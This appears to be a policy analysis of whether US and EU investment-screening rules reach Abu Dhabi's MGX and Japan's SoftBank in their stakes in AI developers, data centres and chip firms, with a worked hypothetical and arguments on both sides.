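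Until 2026, MGX invested mainly Abu Dhabi's own money. By June that year, it had raised close to $50 billion for an AI fund, and the emirate had relied on outside investors for the first time (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). The investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). MGX aims for more than $100 billion in assets across the whole range of AI technology, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

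The outside money does not make the fund less foreign under US rules, because MGX still manages it from Abu Dhabi. It is less certain that MGX meets the 49 per cent state-ownership test for mandatory filings. For a fund, only the state's interest in the general partner counts towards that test. Mubadala belongs to the state, but G42 has private shareholders, including Microsoft, and how MGX's ownership is split between these two founders is unknown. It is also debatable whether shares that members of a ruling family own privately belong to "a foreign state".

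### Stakes in three rival developers

Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists four very large funding rounds that MGX joined in the first five months of 2026. The amounts are for whole rounds, and MGX's share of each is unknown.

| Developer | Month in 2026 | Size of the round | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | January | $20 billion | Participant |
| Anthropic | February | $30 billion | Co-leader |
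| OpenAI | March | $122 billion | Co-leader |
| Anthropic | May | $65 billion | Participant |

The OpenAI round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). MGX also bought more Anthropic shares when that company went public in November. A spokesperson said the whole stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17.

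That figure allows a rough estimate of MGX's stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, puts the two companies' combined holding at 28 per cent, worth over $300 billion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic was therefore worth about $1.1 trillion at that price and about $1.25 trillion at the close. A gain of $20 billion is 1.6 per cent of $1.25 trillion. A profitable stake is worth more than the gain on it, so MGX probably owns at least 1.5 per cent and may own a good deal more.

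Its voting power is smaller than its economic share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Holders of Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, have one vote per share and split the remaining votes. An investor with 2 per cent of the Class A shares would therefore have about 1 per cent of the votes on these matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.

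The shares MGX bought in the public offering therefore gave it little beyond voting rights. Voting rights alone do not make a purchase a covered investment, so this one was very probably not reviewable. The earlier rounds are harder to judge because lead investors in a private company often negotiate rights to information, and it is unknown whether MGX did so at Anthropic or OpenAI.

The xAI holding shows how a target can change after the investor has paid. xAI merged with SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which later sold shares to the public. Before the merger, xAI's clearest basis for TID status was personal data, since it owned the social network X. SpaceX's rockets are on the munitions list, which makes it a producer of critical technology. A shareholder with board rights or technical access at SpaceX would therefore face a stricter filing duty. It is not known which of these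 rights, if any, MGX has.

Varghese reports that MGX also invested in a $5 billion round for Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications from their own data, and in two rounds for Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI.

### Stargate, Aligned and TikTok

Stargate is a project to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI. The companies announced it in January 2025 with a plan to spend $500 billion over four years. They named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the first equity investors but did not give their percentages. CFIUS may be able to review MGX's part in some Stargate sites but not others, because an entirely new site is a greenfield investment and one built around a partner's existing business may not be.

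MGX's largest known position in existing data centres is Aligned Data Centers, a Texas company. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the AI Infrastructure Partnership agreed to buy all of Aligned at a value of about $40 billion. MGX took part both in its own name and through the partnership, which it founded with BlackRock and Microsoft. The buyers have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the business, according to Varghese.

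Whether CFIUS could review MGX's part depends on a shareholders' agreement that is not public. If MGX can veto the budget or the largest leases, it may share control, which would be enough for a review. If BlackRock's managers make all the important decisions, CFIUS could review MGX's part only if Aligned is a TID US business, which is doubtful. Aligned rents space, power and cooling to tenants, and many of its sites are in places such as Phoenix and Dallas, far from any submarine cable landing.

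TikTok's American venture is much easier to classify. It was formed in January 2026 to take over the app's US data and the security of its recommendation system. MGX, Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake took 15 per cent each, and ByteDance, the Chinese parent, kept 19.9 per cent. An MGX executive sits on the board, and the venture holds sensitive data on far more than a million Americans, so MGX has made a covered investment by any ordinary reading. MGX's state ownership alone would not have required a filing, because its 15 per cent stake is below the 25 per cent threshold.

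President Trump had already found in September 2025 that the planned sale satisfied a 2024 law aimed at ByteDance's control of the app. His finding does not show whether CFIUS also examined MGX.

Clear Channel Outdoor (2026), an American billboard company, announced on 7 October that CFIUS had cleared its takeover by Mubadala Capital, part of Mubadala, which co-founded MGX. The clearance shows that CFIUS does not reject an investor simply because Abu Dhabi owns it, but it is weak evidence of how CFIUS would treat an investment in a data centre or a chip designer.

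### SoftBank's "wedding cake"

An executive in SoftBank's group has described its strategy in terms close to cross-sector influence. Marc Ganzi heads DigitalBridge, an American fund manager that SoftBank has just bought and whose funds own data centres and fibre networks. He told the *Financial Times* that Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and head, wants to control three layers of an AI "wedding cake", as relayed by 凤凰网's *英媒：孙正义AI雄心超出软银承受能力，拿什么控制“三层蛋糕”？* (2026). Ganzi matched the model layer to SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, the chip layer to the British chip designer Arm, and the power and data-centre layer to DigitalBridge.

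SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, the first layer, falls short of control. In 2025 SoftBank committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI, of which other investors took on $10 billion, according to FilingReader (2025). SoftBank finished paying that December and put its stake at about 11 per cent. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so the stake does not give SoftBank a proportionate share of board seats. SoftBank's contractual rights at OpenAI are unknown.

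MGX might have to report a right at OpenAI that SoftBank could accept without filing. OpenAI is designing its own AI processors with Broadcom, and if the designs meet the export-control test, OpenAI is a developer of critical technology. An investor who gains a board role or technical access must then file if exports to its country need a licence. Exports of advanced AI chips to the Emirates, where MGX is based, need one, while exports to Japan, where SoftBank is based, generally don't.

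### What happened to SoftBank's purchases

In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to buy Ampere, a California designer of server processors, for $6.5 billion. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025) made the purchase conditional on CFIUS approval. The formal buyer, Silver Bands 6 (US) Corp., was an American company, but SoftBank controlled it, so this extra layer made no legal difference.

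The same announcement discloses that SoftBank already had a small layered stake in the chip designer Ampere before bidding for it. Arm Technology Investment, an affiliate of Arm based in Cambridge, England, held 8.08 per cent of Ampere's votes, and SoftBank is Arm's majority shareholder. Arm was also Ampere's most important technology supplier, because Ampere built its processors under licence from Arm. The stake would not have qualified as an excepted investment despite the affiliate's British address, because each parent must also come from an excepted state, and Japan is not one. It is unknown whether the stake carried any reviewable rights.

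The Federal Trade Commission ended its competition review in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank’s $6.5 Billion Deal for Chip Firm Ampere Wins FTC Nod* (2025). SoftBank completed the purchase on 25 November, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025). A buyer would be reckless to close a chip deal without the CFIUS approval its contract required, so CFIUS probably cleared the purchase. But the parties could have waived that condition, so the closing does not prove clearance.

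SoftBank then bought DigitalBridge. MLex's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge will require US CFIUS, FERC, FCC approvals* (2025) summarises a securities filing that lists the required approvals from CFIUS, the American energy and communications regulators, Singapore's financial authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. In January 2026, The Capitol Forum's *SoftBank/DigitalBridge* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that SoftBank had filed with CFIUS and that the case could test the fast track for investors from allied countries. The purchase closed on 30 September, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge* (2026). CFIUS's decision and any conditions attached to it are unknown.

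Singapore is more open about such cases. Its telecoms regulator, IMDA (2026), arranged to publish its decision letter to Xenith IG, a fibre company in the DigitalBridge case, along with a memorandum explaining its reasons.

SoftBank's plan to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.375 billion needed approval in the EU, China and the United States, according to SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025). European reviewers approved it without conditions earlier in 2026, according to AiSeek's *China blocks SoftBank’s $5.4 billion bid for ABB robotics business* (2026), but it is unclear whether they were security or competition officials. On 4 November SoftBank learned that China had prohibited the part of the deal in China, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). This is the only publicly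 known prohibition in either portfolio. The two companies have not said what will happen to the rest of the deal.

One smaller deal shows how quickly an owner can change. SoftBank bought the American corporate entity of SkyVault AI, a young data-centre company, and then resold it, according to The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm*. A former executive of Megaspeed had helped lead SkyVault, and the United States is investigating Megaspeed over the suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. If an official discovered such a purchase a year later, SoftBank would no longer own the business.

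### One purchase that changes many funds

DigitalBridge cost SoftBank far less than Ampere did, but buying it may have the wider legal effect. DigitalBridge managed about $108 billion in September 2025. Its funds' holdings include the data-centre operators Vantage, Switch and AtlasEdge and the fibre network Zayo, according to Financier Worldwide's *SoftBank to acquire DigitalBridge in $4bn buyout*. SoftBank bought the firm that manages these funds, not the companies the funds own.

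Under US rules, a fund's nationality depends mainly on its manager's, so each fund that DigitalBridge controls very probably became a foreign person on 30 September 2026. CFIUS can treat these funds as foreign buyers in new deals, and their foreign limited partners lose the exception for passive investors.

SoftBank Group says DigitalBridge will remain "a separately managed platform". That may well describe how Ganzi's team works day to day, but SoftBank has control under US law even if it never uses it. The two businesses are also not fully separate. Ganzi says SoftBank will pass infrastructure and power deals to DigitalBridge, receive private-equity deals in return, and be the anchor investor in DigitalBridge's future funds.

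Power is the next layer. In May 2026 DigitalBridge agreed to buy ArcLight Capital Partners, which invests in electricity. If that purchase was still pending after 30 September, the buyer was a foreign-controlled company, and CFIUS could weigh SoftBank's chips, data centres and OpenAI shares as evidence in its review. If the purchase closed earlier, while DigitalBridge was still an American company, SoftBank acquired ArcLight as part of the DigitalBridge deal. Whether the power assets got their own review could therefore depend on which deal closed first.

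SoftBank acquired DigitalBridge's European interests well before the 2026 Regulation's cut-off date, so the Regulation can cover only later purchases in the EU by the same funds.

### The holdings side by side

The table applies the US tests. "Unknown" means that public accounts do not settle the point; a review may have taken place.

| Holding | Covered target? | Reviewable stake? | Foreign owner? | Filing required? | Known outcome |
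|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX in OpenAI | Very probably, through user data | Size and rights unknown | Yes | Depends on its rights and OpenAI's chip designs | Unknown |
| MGX in Anthropic | Very probably, through user data | Not for shares bought in the public offering; other rights unknown | Yes | Not for votes alone | Unknown |
| MGX in xAI, now part of SpaceX | Yes | Size and rights unknown | Yes | Depends on its rights | Unknown |
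| MGX in Stargate | Varies by site | Size and rights unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| MGX in Aligned | Yes if MGX shares control; otherwise doubtful | Size and rights unknown | Yes | Unknown | Deal completed; any review unknown |
| MGX in TikTok's US venture | Yes, through user data | Yes: 15 per cent and a board seat | Yes | Not on the ground of state ownership | President accepted the sale under another law; any CFIUS review unknown |
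| SoftBank in OpenAI | Very probably, through user data | About 11 per cent at the end of 2025; rights unknown | Yes | Unlikely | Unknown |
| SoftBank in Stargate | Varies by site | Size and rights unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| SoftBank's purchase of Ampere | Yes, as a takeover | Yes | Yes | Depends on the export status of its chips | CFIUS approval was a condition; deal completed |
| SoftBank's purchase of DigitalBridge | Yes, as a takeover | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Reportedly filed with CFIUS; deal completed |
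| SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business | Yes, for the American part | Yes | Yes | Depends on the export status of its technology | Approved in Europe; prohibited in China; US result unknown |

Nationality is the easiest test to apply to both investors because neither hides its identity, and every entry in the fourth column is the same. The uncertainty is in the third column, because the rights that decide those entries are in private agreements.

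In the table, an investment's chance of review also seems not to depend on how important it is to AI. MGX's clearest covered investment is in a video app. Its stake in Aligned, whose buildings could house the computers that train large models, may fall outside the law if MGX's partners make the decisions. The rules work as Congress intended for SoftBank, which usually buys whole companies.

### One 8 per cent stake, changed term by term

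An invented example shows which terms matter. A Delaware fund, managed by an American firm in New York, owns 8 per cent of the voting shares in an American model developer. A Gulf sovereign fund supplied half of the Delaware fund's money, so its economic share of the developer is 4 per cent. The sovereign fund has no side letter and no power to appoint, remove or protect the manager. The developer runs a popular chatbot and produces no critical technology, but it is a TID US business because it holds health data on several million identifiable people.

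CFIUS has nothing to review on these terms, because the New York fund is not a foreign person and the sovereign fund has none of the rights that define a covered investment.

Suppose a side letter lets the sovereign fund send an observer to the developer's board. The money, votes and manager stay the same, but CFIUS can now review the arrangement. The developer makes no critical technology and the votes are far below 25 per cent, so nobody has to file and CFIUS would have to find the side letter by itself.

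If the sovereign fund had no observer but could read the developer's unpublished training methods, CFIUS probably still could not review the arrangement, because this developer is covered only for its data. Yet training methods are the information a rival government might most want.

The investment becomes reviewable if the developer also designs AI processors that are on the control list and the sovereign fund can see the designs. The parties must then file before completing the investment if exporting such chips to the Gulf state would need a licence.

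Next, an Abu Dhabi firm replaces the New York manager. The fund becomes a foreign person, but 8 per cent of the votes with no other rights is still not a covered investment, and it would rarely amount to control. An Abu Dhabi manager that puts its own employee on the board makes a covered investment, whereas a New York manager can do the same without a review.

In the final scenario, the developer is in Germany, the date is after 17 January 2028, and the developer's largest model is assumed to be over the AI Act's compute threshold. The Delaware fund is then a foreign investor whoever manages it, because the EU test is where it was formed. With 8 per cent of the votes and no other influence, it probably lacks effective participation and needs no approval. With two board seats, it would very likely have effective participation and need approval before buying the shares. It is uncertain whether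 a single observer would also trigger the approval requirement.

| Terms of the 8 per cent stake | Reviewable? | Filing required? |
|---|---|---|
| US manager, no special rights | No | No |
| Sovereign fund has a board observer | Yes | No |
| Sovereign fund sees training methods | Probably not | No |
| Sovereign fund sees designs for listed chips | Yes | Yes, if exports to its country need a licence |
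| Abu Dhabi manager, votes only | Not without control | No |
| Abu Dhabi manager with a board seat | Yes | No |
| German developer after January 2028, votes only | Probably not | Probably not |
| German developer after January 2028, two board seats | Very probably | Very probably |

In the American rows, CFIUS can review an investment only if a foreign investor holds a listed right, and a fund can be structured so that its foreign investors hold none. The European rows depend on one broad judgement about influence, so their outcomes are harder to plan around and to predict.

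### The case for accepting the money

Developers and host governments have a strong financial argument for accepting foreign investment. AI companies raised a record $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dealroom figures cited by Ya Libnan, and few investors can provide money on that scale. Foreign buyers also take on companies that their existing owners want to sell. Ampere's revenue fell from $152 million in 2022 to $16 million in 2024, when it lost $581 million. Its main owners, the American companies Carlyle and Oracle, were ready to sell.

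The US government has also treated Gulf money as part of an alliance. The White House announced in March 2025 that the Emirates would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later the two governments announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in America at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. American officials see a benefit beyond the money, since G42 might otherwise have built with Chinese equipment. Japan is a treaty ally, and SoftBank answers to its shareholders and lenders rather than to a ministry.

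The investors' rights look limited where anything is known about them. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust can outvote every other shareholder. Amazon and Google hold far more of the company than MGX is likely to, and Lichtenberg points out that they also rent it chips, resell its models and sell rival AI. Any concern about dependence on a shareholder therefore applies more to these two American companies than to MGX. MGX's investments in three rivals may also reassure each of them, because it has no obvious reason to favour one. MGX also has a reputation to protect, since it wants to invest $100 billion, much of it other people's money.

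### The case for concern

Critics point out that MGX and G42 share a chairman who is also responsible for his country's security. The companies are separate and have separate staff, but the information MGX receives as a shareholder and the information G42 receives as a customer could both reach him. This could happen without any agreement between the companies, and a review of any single purchase will not show it.

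MGX's stakes in three rival developers look less reassuring when we consider what commercial information it could receive. An early investor in a private company usually hears about its finances, computing needs and next funding round. MGX could hear this from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at about the same time, while it was part-owner of a company that leases data-centre space. CFIUS's technical-access test does not cover such commercial information. It is unknown what MGX has actually learned.

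A company's dependence on investors' money can also give them influence without votes. In a 2025 staff memo obtained by *WIRED*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that investors who might join future rounds could acquire "soft power" over a company, and that Anthropic should accept Gulf money only on narrow financial terms and refuse further demands. The memo shows that management recognised the danger but took the money anyway because competitors would take it.

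Chips are the most contentious part of the relationship. The Emirates need American licences to import advanced processors, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. OpenAI plans to use part of the Abu Dhabi campus, with SoftBank among the partners. A developer that has an Abu Dhabi shareholder and plans to run its models in Abu Dhabi has two reasons to want those licences granted. Critics fear that Abu Dhabi will get access to chips in return for its investment, and that some of the technology could then reach China. American officials answer that the licences carry security and reporting conditions, which investment screening could not impose on a campus abroad.

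SoftBank's debt raises a different worry. 凤凰网 reports that in the autumn of 2026 SoftBank began one of the largest sales of high-yield ("junk") bonds on record to pay for its OpenAI investment, while OpenAI postponed its listing. If OpenAI's value fell sharply, SoftBank might have to sell Arm shares, Ampere or DigitalBridge quickly. CFIUS could review a foreign buyer of the American businesses, but under pressure from creditors and with OpenAI's data centres half built.

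The strongest grounds for concern about MGX are shared direction and private information, which are matters of structure. The assumption that a small shareholder can give orders is the weakest part of the case. The defence is strongest for Anthropic, whose voting rules are public, and weakest for Aligned and Stargate, whose shareholder agreements are not. OpenAI, Stargate's partners and Aligned's owners could settle much of the argument by publishing what each foreign state-linked investor may see, veto or appoint. CFIUS would need the same facts, and there is less reason to keep most of them secret than there is for the technology.
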